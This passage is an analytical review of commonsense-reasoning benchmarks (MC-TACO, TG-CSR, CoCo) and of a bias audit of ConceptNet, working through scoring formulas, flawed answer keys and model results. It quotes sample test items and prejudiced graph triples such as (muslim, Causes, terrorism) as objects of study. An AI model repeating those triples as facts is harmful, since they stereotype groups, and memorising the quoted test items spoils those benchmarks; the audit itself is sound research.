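A system labels each answer separately as likely or not. Zhou and colleagues report exact match, which is the share of questions for which the system labels every answer correctly, and F1, which is calculated for each question and then averaged. Suppose a system accepts *30 minutes*, *1 hour* and *9 hours* for the chairman's speech. It has accepted both correct answers and one wrong one, so the question gets an F1 of 80% but scores zero for exact match.

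| System | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Accepting every answer | 49.8% | 12.1% |
| BERT | 66.1% | 39.6% |
| BERT, with units converted | 69.9% | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa | 72.3% | 43.6% |
| One person | 87.1% | 75.8% |

BERT confused *1 hour* with *9 hours* in the question about the chairman. It had apparently learned that speeches are measured in minutes and hours, but not how long they usually last. Converting quantities to their most natural unit, such as *30 months* to *2.5 years*, raised BERT's exact-match score by only three points, so unfamiliar units explained only a small part of the difficulty.

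Zhou and colleagues point out that exact match is far below F1 for every trained system, but only 11 points below it for the person. They suggest that the systems judged each answer by its wording instead of working from a single idea of how long the event takes. The gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because ordinary errors are enough to produce a wide gap. Questions have seven answers on average, so if mistakes fell at random, a system that labelled 96% of answers correctly would get all seven right 75% of the time, and one that labelled 89% correctly would do so only 44% of the time. The chairman's nine-hour speech is better evidence, but it is only one example.

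The human score is also a rough guide, since it comes from one expert who answered 100 questions. The models are from 2019, and their scores are as out of date as those for NumerSense.

### TG-CSR: starting from a theory

NumerSense and MC-TACO each fill one gap. In *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, Santos, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid such gaps by deciding what a test should cover before looking for material for it. They object that nobody has shown that ATOMIC's nine relations are representative of common sense, and that Social IQa covers a broad mixture of abilities without defining them.

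TG-CSR, the test by Santos and colleagues, takes its categories from Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, who studied what people need to know to plan. Gordon and Hobbs collected planning strategies from ten areas of life, found 988 terms common to all ten, and sorted them into 48 groups. TG-CSR uses nine of the groups: time, space, physical entities, values and quantities, activities, goals, scheduling, world states and emotions. Santos and colleagues chose the first eight largely because people in an earlier experiment had agreed on which sentences belonged to them. They added emotions to include at least one psychological category.

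The questions belong to four situations: a holiday abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a visit to the dentist. Several ask for exactly what the graphs lack. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, give examples from the camping trip:

- Time: How long might it take to set up a small tent? (*5 min*, *1 h*, *9 days*)
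- Values: How many people can sleep in a small tent? (*1*, *2*, *9*)
- Space: Where is the best place to carry your water bottle on a hike? (*in a backpack*, *in a coat pocket*, *1000 feet*)

The researchers wrote answers for each question, then paired every question with all the answers written for its category. This produces many wrong answers with little effort, but some, such as carrying a bottle in *1000 feet*, are easy to reject on grammar alone. Six people rated how well each answer fitted. The researchers counted *good fit* and *very good fit* as yes, and *not sure* and *bad fit* as no, then used the most common label as the correct one.

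#### Results and costs

On the 173 test pairs about the holiday, people scored an F1 of 79.9%, and random guessing would score about 35%. The best of four versions of T0, a family of models trained on many kinds of task, scored 60.3%. The other three scored 15%, 8% and 0%, because they answered no to almost everything and F1 gives no credit for rejecting wrong answers. Their scores probably reflect this tendency more than a lack of common sense. By early 2024, Kejriwal and colleagues knew of no language model with an accuracy above 80% on TG-CSR.

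Those results are totals, although the benchmark was based on a theory so that it could show which kinds of common sense a model lacks. An anonymous reviewer of another 2022 version of the paper, *A Theoretically-Grounded Benchmark for the Evaluation of Machine Common Sense*, made this objection and asked for results by category. Such results would be imprecise because they would rest on few questions. *TG-CSR* (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023) reports two to five questions per category in each situation, so the whole test has at most 20 about time, compared with MC-TACO's 440 about duration alone.

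The categories were also hard to apply. If someone asks when to schedule an activity, the answer could be *10:00 AM*, which is a time, or *after eating breakfast*, which is an activity. Santos and colleagues classified each question by the type of its answer. That made the labels consistent, but two questions that need the same knowledge can fall into different categories.

The theory also did not prevent disagreement about what common sense is. The researchers and annotators disagreed about what to pack in a suitcase, in which order, and whether wine belongs at a picnic, and they dropped the items they could not agree on. Kejriwal and colleagues then measured the remaining disagreement by having the same six people label every item in two formats, once with the four-step rating and once as a true-or-false statement, which made 2,379 items in all. On the bad-weather questions, the share of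 yes answers varied much more between annotators with the rating scale (a standard deviation of 16 percentage points) than with the true-or-false statements (5 points).

When Kejriwal and colleagues scored each person against the other five, accuracy was usually above 85%, with a margin of error of 3 to 5 points. Each set has only 224 to 340 items, and a test of that size would have a margin of about 4 points even with a perfect answer key, though they present the margin as a sign of how much disagreement between annotators can affect scores. More questions would narrow the margin, but people would have to write and label them. Labelling is the quicker part, and took each person between 15 and 35 minutes per set, or about two to five hours for all eight.

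Another reviewer suggested using the theory differently, by having people sort the questions in existing commonsense tests into its categories. This would show what those tests cover without the expense of making a new one. It could also show how many of their questions are about time or quantity, regardless of which relation they came from.

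## CoCo: questions generated automatically from ATOMIC

Most tests built from ConceptNet and ATOMIC depend on people to write or check the questions, which limits their size. CoCo (Consistency of Commonsense) has about 97,000 questions on ATOMIC's events, grouped into 39,002 sets. In *On the Consistency of Commonsense in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated all of them automatically with templates, sampling programs and a few small language models. They wanted to test whether a model that has learned a fact can also apply it, so each harder question comes with simple ones about the triples behind it.

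### Questions generated for training

Researchers had already generated questions this way to train models. In *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020) made 535,000 training questions from ATOMIC and another 157,000 from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata. They trained models on these questions, then tested the models on questions that people had written.

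A program turns each ATOMIC triple into a sentence and cuts off the tail, which becomes the correct answer. In one question, Robin takes the fifth (refuses to testify), and the model must say what Robin wanted as a result. The correct answer is *withhold information*, and the distractors are *go to the cinema* and *hear what they think*. Distractors come from other triples that have the same relation and whose heads share no important word with the question. The program also excludes any distractor that ATOMIC lists as a correct answer.

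Ma and colleagues wanted distractors to be informative (related to the question) and fair (clearly wrong), but these aims conflict. When a program kept only the questions that were hard for a model, many of the remaining questions had distractors that were also correct. RoBERTa scored 63.1% on Social IQa after training on questions with random distractors and 51.8% after training on the hard questions, though the hard set was also much smaller.

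Even the questions with random distractors had many faults. Five researchers answered a sample of 100 and scored 78.0% on the questions from ATOMIC and 80.7% on the rest. Ma and colleagues judged all three options valid for one question about what a person can do.

Such faults matter less in training, where many good questions can outweigh a bad one, than in a test, where a model loses the point if it gives a sensible answer to a bad question. Without the generated questions, RoBERTa scored only 47.3% on Social IQa. *CAR* (2023) used the same evaluation and added ATOMIC triples with more abstract events. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*, then added questions that chain several triples together. They report that one model averaged 71.8% on five tests after training on ATOMIC questions like those of Ma and colleagues,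 73.9% with the abstract triples added, and 75.1% with the chained questions added as well.

### One football game, three tasks

CoCo has three tasks, which Li and colleagues call memorization, comprehension and application. They illustrate them with a football game.

| Task | Question, reworded | Answer key | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | What is the effect on PersonX of playing a football game? | feel tired | get hurt, shed tears, feel happy, get angry |
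| Comprehension | What is the effect on PersonX of playing sport? | feel tired | have lunch, feel happy, feel sad, get disappointed |
| Application | What does PersonX want to do after the effect of playing a football game? | take a rest | eat, feel sad, get hurt, leave |

The first question comes from the triple (PersonX played a football game, xEffect, feel tired). The second replaces the game with something more general. The third adds the triple (PersonX feels tired, xWant, take a rest), and the model has to work out the step in between.

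The memorization task has 18,000 single questions. Each of the 13,060 comprehension sets has one question about the original triple and three about more abstract versions. Each of the 7,942 application sets has one chained question and a separate question for every triple in the chain.

The researchers argue that this design reduces the effect of data contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. A correct answer to a chained question counts for more if the model also knows the triples. The name *memorization* is misleading for the first task, because a person or a model could work out that football is tiring without having seen ATOMIC. The term "recall" below refers to these single-triple questions, with the same reservation.

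### Choosing triples and distractors

ATOMIC contains many similar triples, so a purely random sample would be repetitive. For each of the nine relations, Li and colleagues chose 2,000 varied triples:

1. A language model represents each triple as a list of numbers, so that triples with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. A program links each triple to the 150 most similar ones.
3. Each triple gets a score based on how many unchosen triples link to it. An unchosen triple counts in full if it links to nothing already chosen, as a tenth if it links to one chosen triple, as a hundredth if it links to two, and so on.
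4. The program chooses the triple with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats.

The first triples chosen are therefore typical of large groups of similar triples, and later ones tend to come from groups not yet represented. The selection doesn't depend on whether a triple is true, and the paper describes no check on the truth of the recall questions.

Each question gets four distractors. Two are random phrases from anywhere in the graph, and two come from triples connected to the question's own but aren't listed as answers. The random ones can be very easy to reject. For example, when PersonX throws stones at PersonY, the effect on PersonY can't be *to block the sun from their eyes*, because the grammar is wrong. *Benchmarking Commonsense Knowledge Base Population with an Effective Evaluation Dataset* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had already criticised evaluations that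 rely on random wrong answers as inaccurate.

The connected distractors can be reasonable answers, and although people checked every question in Social IQa, they didn't check every one in CoCo. One published example asks how PersonY feels after PersonX plays PersonY's guitar. The answer marked correct is *interested*, and *positive* counts as wrong. Another asks what PersonX wants to do after kicking a ball. The answer marked correct is *to score a goal*, but the options also include *to rest up* and *to be noticed*.

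### Making an event abstract

The comprehension task uses a method from He and colleagues, who argue that people cope with new situations by treating them as examples of familiar concepts. For example, someone who has never heard of chickenpox can infer a lot about it after learning that it is a contagious disease. In their notation, "PersonX gets [disease]" is an abstract event that covers events such as getting the flu or a cold. A program can use the triple (PersonX gets [disease], xWant, see a doctor) to answer questions about diseases that ATOMIC never mentions.

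Abstraction can also make a true triple false. Chickenpox causes a rash, but diseases in general don't. Choosing the concept takes some understanding too, since a hot dog is not a dog and a cup of tea is mainly tea. He and colleagues had people judge possible concepts for 92,000 things and situations in ATOMIC's events, along with 81,000 of the resulting triples. They used these judgements to build Abstract ATOMIC, which has 2.9 million abstract triples.

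Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Abstract ATOMIC and used it to generate five concepts for each of 20,000 events. For the football game, it generated *sport*, *tiring event*, *exercise*, *activities* and *video games*, and a filter removed the last two. About 13,000 events had at least three concepts left, and these became the comprehension sets.

Many of the surviving suggestions are hardly more abstract than the original. For a dog, CoCo has *loyal companion*, *four-legged friend* and *faithful friend*. For a college, it has *university* and *post-secondary institution*. A model can pass these questions by knowing synonyms. The question of how PersonX feels after a *tiring event* is easier still, because it contains the answer. Abstraction also doesn't fix a poor triple. In one set, the question is what PersonY wants after PersonX "achieves anticipated impact", and the listed answer is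 *to see*.

### Vera, the plausibility filter

The filter is Vera, a model that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained to judge whether everyday statements are true. It scores each statement from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), with 0.5 as the dividing line. It was trained on about 7 million true and false statements, which a program made from 19 question-answering datasets and two knowledge bases.

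On question sets it hadn't trained on, Vera was right about 82% to 83% of the time. It gave a score of 0.04 to the false statement that a marble would sink in mercury because it is less dense, and 0.96 to the corrected version. But it gave 0.80 to the false statement that a triangle can have a diagonal. Liu and colleagues warn that Vera isn't very robust to paraphrase or negation. They also didn't train it to handle long statements with several parts, like CoCo's chained questions.

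One of the two knowledge bases was ATOMIC 2020, which includes all of ATOMIC. Vera learned to treat these triples as true and versions with a randomly substituted subject as false. It is therefore not an independent check on ATOMIC, and it is likely to be better at spotting a mismatched event and outcome than at spotting a mistake by one of ATOMIC's crowdworkers.

Fang and colleagues checked some of the triples that Vera had scored. They found 4 of 40 plausible among those scored between 0 and 0.1, and 20 of 40 among those scored around 0.5. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore removes some plausible triples and keeps some implausible ones.

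### Four ways to chain triples

CoCo's chained questions are logical queries, which search a graph for something that meets several conditions at once. In the table below, *h* is an event given in the question, *V* is a hidden event the model has to work out, and *t* is the answer. The expression r(h, t) means that relation *r* links *h* to *t*, and ∧ means "and". The letters in the names stand for projection (following a link) and intersection (finding what two links have in common).

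| Query | Conditions | Example from CoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 2i | r₁(h₁, t) ∧ r₂(h₂, t) | What filling PersonY's glass suggests about PersonX, and how PersonX feels after getting a beer: *tipsy* |
| 2p | r₁(h₁, V) ∧ r₂(V, t) | Doing hair and makeup makes PersonX look pretty, which first requires *curling hair* |
| ip | r₁(h₁, V) ∧ r₂(h₂, V) ∧ r₃(V, t) | Working hard and being deserving both point to a promotion, after which PersonX *learns a new language* |
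| pi | r₁(h₁, V) ∧ r₂(h₂, t) ∧ r₃(V, t) | Asking for a date leads to getting one, which suggests that PersonX is *attractive*, as does losing twenty pounds |

Finding chains in ATOMIC takes some preparation because heads are sentences ("PersonX says sorry") and tails are usually phrases ("to say sorry"). Li and colleagues used simple rules to turn the tails into sentences that could match heads. Fang and colleagues, who developed the method on ATOMIC 2020, also merged phrases with nearly the same meaning, which raised the number of 2p chains they could find from 7,382 to 405,492.

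Templates turn each chain into a question, and the wording is often awkward. The football question is about "what PersonX wants to do after the effect on PersonX" of the game. Vera then rates the five options, and a program discards the question unless exactly one seems correct. Li and colleagues started with 3,000 questions of each type and kept 83% of the 2i questions, 71% of 2p, 67% of ip and 44% of pi.

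The promotion question passed this filter despite two apparent faults. The template asks what PersonX needed to do before working hard, but people usually work hard before they get promoted. One distractor is that PersonX orders a cake, which is at least as likely after a promotion as learning a new language.

### The five scores

CoCo reports five scores. In these formulas, a triple counts as recalled if the model answers its single question correctly.

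- MemScore = recall questions answered correctly ÷ all recall questions
- ComScore = the average share of abstract questions answered correctly, counting only sets whose original triple the model recalled
- ReaScore = chained questions answered correctly ÷ all chained questions
- FaiScore = chained questions answered correctly with every triple recalled ÷ chained questions answered correctly
- AppScore = chained questions answered correctly with every triple recalled ÷ sets with every triple recalled

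Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 recall questions correctly, so its MemScore is 80%. In a comprehension test with four sets of three abstract questions, it recalls the original triple for three sets and answers 3, 2 and 1 of their abstract questions correctly. Its ComScore is (1 + 2/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3, or 67%. The fourth set doesn't count, even if the model gets all three of its abstract questions right.

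Now suppose the model also takes ten application sets, with these results:

| | Chained question right | Chained question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every triple recalled | 4 | 1 |
| At least one triple missed | 2 | 3 |

The ReaScore is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The FaiScore (for faithfulness) is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, and the AppScore is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

One disputed entry in the answer key can change these figures considerably. Suppose that in one of the two sets in the lower left, the model missed only the football triple, because it chose *get hurt*. If the test accepted that answer, the set would move up a row, and the same model's FaiScore would rise from 67% to 83% and its AppScore from 80% to 83%.

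### GPT-4o compared with people

Li and colleagues tested seven models. The strongest was GPT-4o, from 2024, and one of the weakest was Mistral 7B.

| Score | People | GPT-4o, default prompt | GPT-4o, KnowCoT prompt | Mistral 7B, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemScore (recall) | 90.5% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 60.9% |
| ComScore | 94.4% | 87.4% | 89.2% | 78.7% |
| ReaScore | 87.8% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 52.4% |
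| FaiScore (faithfulness) | 90.3% | 49.7% | 55.5% | 42.9% |
| AppScore | 93.5% | 75.1% | 80.4% | 68.2% |
| Average | 91.3% | 71.4% | 75.1% | 60.6% |

KnowCoT, the researchers' own prompt, instructs the model to identify the main event, recall a relevant triple and then work out the answer. The prompt also explains that a triple has a head event, a relation and a tail event, so some of its benefit may come from showing the model how ATOMIC organises knowledge.

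The paper reports that GPT-4o, using the KnowCoT prompt, scores 17.7% below people overall and 38.5% below them on faithfulness, relative to the human score. In percentage points, the gaps are 16.2 and 34.8 with KnowCoT, and 19.9 and 40.6 with the default prompt. The paper also reports an "absolute gain of 14.81%" from KnowCoT on the three application scores, which is the sum of three gains of between 3.7 and 5.8 points.

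GPT-4o's recall varied widely between relations. The table compares its recall with the share of ATOMIC triples that raters accepted when Hwang and colleagues measured the graph's accuracy.

| Relation | GPT-4o's recall | ATOMIC triples accepted |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| xNeed | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| xReact | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| oReact | 82.8% | 87.7% |
| xWant | 79.9% | 88.4% |
| xAttr | 76.3% | 91.0% |
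| xEffect | 75.7% | 87.2% |
| oWant | 71.8% | 89.5% |
| oEffect | 71.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-4o's scores vary by 23 points across relations, but the accuracy of the triples varies by only about 6. Errors in ATOMIC therefore don't explain why GPT-4o did better on some relations than on others. It scored high on xNeed, the least accurate relation. Its 94.0% on xIntent is higher than the share of xIntent triples that raters accepted, which is possible because an unsound triple can still supply the best of five options.

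The number of reasonable answers may explain more. An act usually has a few obvious motives, such as playing football to win or to have fun, but it can affect other people in many ways. Li and colleagues conclude that models know more about intentions than about effects. That may be true, but a model that knew both equally well would show the same pattern if the questions about effects had more good answers.

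### Missing knowledge or disputed keys

Li and colleagues treat a wrong answer to a recall question as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. In the football question, *get hurt* and *feel happy* are both plausible effects of playing. A model that chooses one of them may still know that football is tiring. To answer correctly, it has to pick the most typical effect, but the question doesn't state this.

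Some evidence supports the researchers' reading. People scored 90.5% on recall, about 11 points more than GPT-4o, so they could usually tell which option the answer key marked correct. The paper describes the human results only as a "sampling test" and doesn't give the number of people or questions. Separately, one of the researchers answered 100 random questions and agreed with the key on 87. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 79% to 92%, and this person knew how CoCo worked. An undergraduate who checked 100 questions for readability found 94 understandable.

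The application results give another way to test the claim. The paper doesn't report the share of sets in which GPT-4o recalled every triple, but this share equals ReaScore × FaiScore ÷ AppScore. One can then calculate how often GPT-4o answered the chained question correctly after missing at least one triple. The results below are for the default prompt.

| Query | Chained questions right | Every triple recalled | Right when every triple was recalled | Right when at least one was missed |
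|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2i | 81.7% | 49% | 90.9% | 73% |
| 2p | 45.5% | 53% | 53.9% | 36% |
| ip | 57.9% | 35% | 72.0% | 50% |
| pi | 75.5% | 34% | 83.6% | 71% |

Recalling the triples clearly helped. But GPT-4o also answered more than 70% of the 2i and pi questions correctly when it supposedly lacked some of the necessary knowledge, compared with 20% for guessing. Li and colleagues suspect contamination or hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned the triple but chosen another reasonable option in the recall question. Or it may not have needed the triple, because in both types of question one of the given events leads straight to the answer. For example, someone who knows that losing weight can make a person look attractive can ignore the part about the date.

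The same calculation makes GPT-4o's low faithfulness less surprising. On average, it recalled every triple for only about 43% of the chained questions. If its chained answers were unrelated to its recall, its FaiScore would still be about 43%, so its score of 49.7% mostly reflects how hard it is to get two or three recall questions all right. The human scores imply that people recalled every triple for about 85% of the chained questions. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it recalled about 70% of the individual triples in these sets, compared with 79.8% in the recall task. The questions behind the chains were therefore either harder or less reliable.

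Li and colleagues also conclude that models struggle with multi-step reasoning, since the models scored lowest on 2p and ip questions. But GPT-4o scored 30 points higher on pi questions than on 2p questions, even though pi questions also involve a hidden event and have one more triple. The number of possible answers may matter more than the number of steps. In Fang and colleagues' data, a 2p query had 7.93 answers on average, while a 2i query had 1.09. The football question leaves the effect of the game unspecified, and a player who is hungry afterwards will want to eat, which is one of the distractors.

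### How errors compound

Raters accepted 88.5% of ATOMIC's triples. If errors are independent, the chance that every triple in a question is sound is 78% for two triples (0.885 × 0.885) and 69% for three. So before filtering, about a fifth of the 2i and 2p questions, which use two triples, and nearly a third of the ip and pi questions, which use three, would have at least one unsound triple. Errors may not be independent, and Vera removes some of the faulty questions.

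A chain of sound triples can still be unsound. Football can lead to an injury, and an injured person may want to call an ambulance, but few people want to call an ambulance after a football game. Each step is reasonable in its own context, but the chain loses that context because ATOMIC uses the same phrase, *PersonX gets hurt*, for a bruised knee and a car crash.

Fang and colleagues measured the combined effect of such problems. They used Vera to remove doubtful triples, built chains from the rest and used ChatGPT to turn the events into short stories. Crowdworkers judged the answer that the program had taken from the graph to be correct only 52.1% of the time. That is well below the 83% one would expect for pairs of triples from ATOMIC 2020, or the 76% for groups of three, although some of the stories may have introduced new problems.

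The crowdworkers also found 23.5% of the distractors plausible. If each of a question's four distractors independently had that chance of being plausible, about two thirds of the questions would have at least one plausible wrong option. Fang and colleagues used the crowdworkers' judgements to correct the 1,317 questions in their test, and added the option that none of the answers is correct. CoCo uses their queries and templates but has no such human check, and Vera is its only protection against several correct answers in a chained question.

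Faulty answer keys can't explain all of the models' difficulties. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 44.6% on Fang and colleagues' corrected questions, and 57.4% when it saw eight worked examples and reasoned step by step. A much smaller model trained on similar questions scored 63.8%. The crowdworkers agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.445), and Fang and colleagues don't report a human score, so it is hard to say how much higher a model could reasonably score.

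### The researchers' replies and newer evidence

Li and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They examined 100 errors in each of the three application scores for Mistral, Llama and GPT-4. Their categories include correct answers that the scoring counted as wrong, and chained questions that a model answered correctly using knowledge other than the listed triples. They found the second kind rare and conclude that a model still generally needs the listed triples. In most of the faithfulness errors, the model had recalled some but not all of the triples.

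This reply doesn't settle the matter, because the category for partial knowledge relies on the recall keys. A model that chose *get hurt* for the football game would count as having partial knowledge. It would be better to ask about each option separately, as MC-TACO does. If a model accepts both *feel tired* and *get hurt*, it has the knowledge and only ranked the options differently.

The researchers also found that GPT-4 gave no answer more often than the smaller models. They suggest that it lacked the knowledge or was more likely to indicate that it did. It may also have given no answer because several options were equally good or none was good.

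The CoCo paper lists three limitations. CoCo doesn't fully cover temporal reasoning, causality or the wider context of an event. Its templates don't reflect the variety of ordinary language. And because it relies on ATOMIC, its results may not apply to other kinds of common sense.

Faulty answer keys directly affect the figures behind CoCo's main claims, which are about how far models fall short of people and how often they contradict themselves. Removing the faulty questions might still leave the models' ranking much the same, as Gevers and Daelemans found for most of the tests they compared.

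Newer models still have trouble with consistency. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared how models rated the likelihood of the same events in two experiments with slightly different prompts. GPT-5.4, when reasoning step by step, was the only model to give the same rating more than 80% of the time for both typical and atypical events. People were much more consistent. This comparison is better evidence of inconsistency than CoCo's faithfulness score because it checks each model only against its own ratings and so needs no answer key. However, it doesn't test whether a model can combine several facts.

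## Stereotypes in ConceptNet and their route into tests

ConceptNet's volunteers could enter any sentence, and some entered their prejudices. The graph contains triples such as (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing). A test built from such a triple may reward a model for agreeing with it. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was the first attempt to measure how common these triples are. It audited ConceptNet 5.7 and GenericsKB, the collection of general statements that supplied training sentences for NumerSense.

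### Overgeneralization and disparity

The audit measures two harms. Overgeneralization means attributing a good or bad quality to everyone in a group, as the triple about lawyers does. Disparity means treating groups unequally, either by storing many more triples about some groups than others or by describing some more favourably.

Both measures use a label of favourable, unfavourable or neutral for each triple. For a group *t*, let N(t) be the number of triples that mention it, N⁻(t) the number of unfavourable ones and N⁺(t) the number of favourable ones.

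- Prejudice: O⁻(t) = 100 × N⁻(t) ÷ N(t)
- Favouritism: O⁺(t) = 100 × N⁺(t) ÷ N(t)
- Disparity in representation: D_R = the average, over all groups, of (N(t) − mean N)²
- Disparity in overgeneralization: D_O = the average, over all groups, of (O(t) − mean O)², calculated separately for O⁻ and O⁺

Suppose a graph covers only two groups.

| Group | Triples | Unfavourable | Favourable | O⁻ | O⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
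| Lawyers | 20 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Teachers | 60 | 6 | 15 | 10% | 25% |

The groups average 40 triples and each differs from that by 20, so D_R is 20², or 400. The prejudice scores average 15% and each differs from that by 5 points, so D_O is 25. For favouritism, D_O is 100. These are variances, so their square roots (20 triples, 5 points and 10 points) are easier to interpret.

The formulas count every triple with an unfavourable tone without checking whether it generalizes, so a true statement that firefighters do dangerous work could raise the prejudice score for firefighters.

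### What the audit found

Mehrabi and colleagues took 321 group names from StereoSet, a dataset for detecting stereotypes in language models, and added eight more, for a total of 329. The names cover origin, gender, religion and profession, and include words such as *she* and *church*. The categories do not include social class, age, disability or sexual orientation, and the researchers acknowledge leaving out non-binary people.

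They found over 100,000 ConceptNet triples with one of these names as head or tail and used templates to turn them into sentences. VADER, a rule-based program, then labelled each sentence's sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the wording is. A version of BERT labelled its regard, meaning whether the sentence makes the group look good or bad.

The researchers hid the group's name from both programs so that it couldn't affect the label. A later study by Lee and Kim (2024), *Improving Commonsense Bias Classification by Mitigating the Influence of Demographic Terms*, supports this precaution. They trained classifiers on the audit's human labels without hiding the names, and BERT labeled "Iraq causes war" neutral and "Sweden causes war" negative, while people labeled both negative.

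| | ConceptNet | GenericsKB |
|---|---|---|
| Polarized statements, by sentiment | 4.5% | 36.5% |
| Polarized statements, by regard | 3.4% | 38.6% |
| Spread in the number of statements per group | 376 | 488 |
| Spread in negative regard between groups | 3.0 points | 15.4 points |

"Polarized" covers both favourable and unfavourable statements. The spreads are standard deviations, calculated from the published variances. The University of Southern California's news article on the research, *That's Just Common Sense* (Gruet, 2022), reported bias in "up to 38.6%" of facts in its headline. That figure is for GenericsKB, and the corresponding figure for ConceptNet is 3.4%.

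ConceptNet has a low share of polarized triples on average, but the share varies widely between groups. Measured by regard, about 2% of its triples on origins were polarized, compared with 6% for gender, 10% for religion and 13% for professions. For individual groups, up to 17% of triples showed negative regard and up to 30% showed positive sentiment.

The number of triples per group ranged from none to thousands, with an average of a little over 300 and a standard deviation of 376. Scores for groups with few triples are unreliable, because one negative triple out of ten gives a group a prejudice score of 10%.

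### How rough the percentages are

To test the two programs, Mehrabi and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each of about 1,000 of the ConceptNet sentences. The table shows how well the programs found the triples that the crowdworkers considered prejudiced. Precision is the share of a program's "unfavourable" labels that the crowdworkers agreed with, and recall is the share of the prejudiced triples that the program found.

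| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Regard | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Sentiment | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| List of loaded words | 0.47 | 0.11 |

About two thirds of the triples that the regard classifier labelled as prejudiced were false alarms. It also missed some prejudiced triples, which partly offsets the false alarms in its count. If it labels 100 triples as prejudiced, 34 of them are, and these make up 70% of all the prejudiced triples, so the true number is about 49. By this estimate, the classifier's count is about twice the true number. The same calculation for sentiment suggests a count of only half the true number. Both corrections are approximate because the researchers deliberately included many polarized triples in the sample, which probably inflated the measured recall. Agreement among the crowdworkers was also modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38.

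A few percent is still a reasonable estimate for ConceptNet as a whole, but the scores for individual groups are much less certain. For example, Mehrabi and colleagues present the British as an extreme case of overgeneralization, in both directions. However, the phrases behind the negative labels include *accident and emergency*, *actual bodily harm*, *barking mad* and *blind man's buff*, which look like dictionary entries that Wiktionary marks as British usage. *Accident and emergency* is the British name for a hospital department, not a negative claim about British people. The phrases for *female* mix real prejudice (*weaker sex*) with medical vocabulary (*cervical cancer*).

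### COMET and a story generator

Mehrabi and colleagues next tested two models trained on ConceptNet. One was COMET, which generates new tails for a given head and relation. They paired each of the 329 group names with each of 34 relations and collected COMET's ten most likely answers for each pair. This produced 112,000 triples, including (muslim, Causes, terrorism) and (mexican, Causes, poverty). Measured by regard, about 22% of the triples were polarized, far more than in ConceptNet itself, and negative regard averaged about 25% for the religious terms.

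COMET may have amplified ConceptNet's prejudices, but the two are not directly comparable. Most of ConceptNet consists of links between words, while COMET had to complete every relation for every group. For example, it had to complete the relation for what Mexicans cause, with no way to reject it as meaningless. This version of COMET also started from OpenAI's first GPT model, which had already learned from a large amount of text.

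The second model was a story generator based on GPT-2, with extra training on ConceptNet and ATOMIC. It wrote 12,000 story sentences from about 3,000 opening sentences. For some religious terms, as many as 60% of the sentences were negative. In one story, the narrator tries to convince people that Hinduism is wrong. Mehrabi and colleagues report no comparison with the generator before its training on the graphs, so the result doesn't show how much of the hostility came from the graphs.

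In *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) trained COMET on combinations of three language models and two knowledge graphs. The larger models were more nuanced in their biases, but more biased than the smaller ones in certain categories, such as what religions are useful for. The researchers attribute this to larger models learning more from text. Cleaning the graph would therefore remove only part of the bias.

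### Filtering and its cost

Mehrabi and colleagues removed every ConceptNet triple that either program had labelled favourable or unfavourable, retrained COMET on the rest, and had crowdworkers compare the two versions of COMET. The crowdworkers saw the top answers for the relations CapableOf, Causes and HasProperty. They judged whether each triple was neutral about the group and whether it was valid common sense.

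| Groups | Neutral, before | Neutral, after | Valid, before | Valid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7% | 60.2% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Religion | 43.5% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Gender | 56.4% | 58.9% | 63.9% | 60.3% |
| Profession | 57.0% | 62.2% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| All | 55.8% | 60.5% | 55.8% | 49.9% |

(The two overall figures for the original COMET are the same by coincidence.)

Filtering made the output somewhat more neutral, but about 40% of it was still polarized. Quality fell mainly for origin and religion, where COMET was already relatively weak. For professions, the output became more neutral with no loss of validity.

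The paper doesn't establish why quality fell. One likely reason is that many of the labels were false alarms, so the filter removed a good deal of sound knowledge. It also removed favourable triples, many of which may have been true. A test builder who needs only a few thousand triples could avoid most of this loss by using the programs to find suspicious triples and letting people decide which to remove.

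### Screening in ATOMIC 2020

For ATOMIC 2020, Hwang and colleagues had crowdworkers review ConceptNet's CapableOf, HasProperty and MotivatedByGoal triples one by one. In describing this step, the researchers don't say how many triples the crowdworkers removed or what counted as prejudice.

Dropping RelatedTo also happened to remove the triple about dishonest lawyers. But the list of relations for individual review did not include AtLocation, Desires or UsedFor. ConceptNet contains (church, AtLocation, child molesters) and (greece, AtLocation, corrupt politicians), and no step in the described procedure targeted such triples. The random check of a tenth of each relation's triples was for validity.

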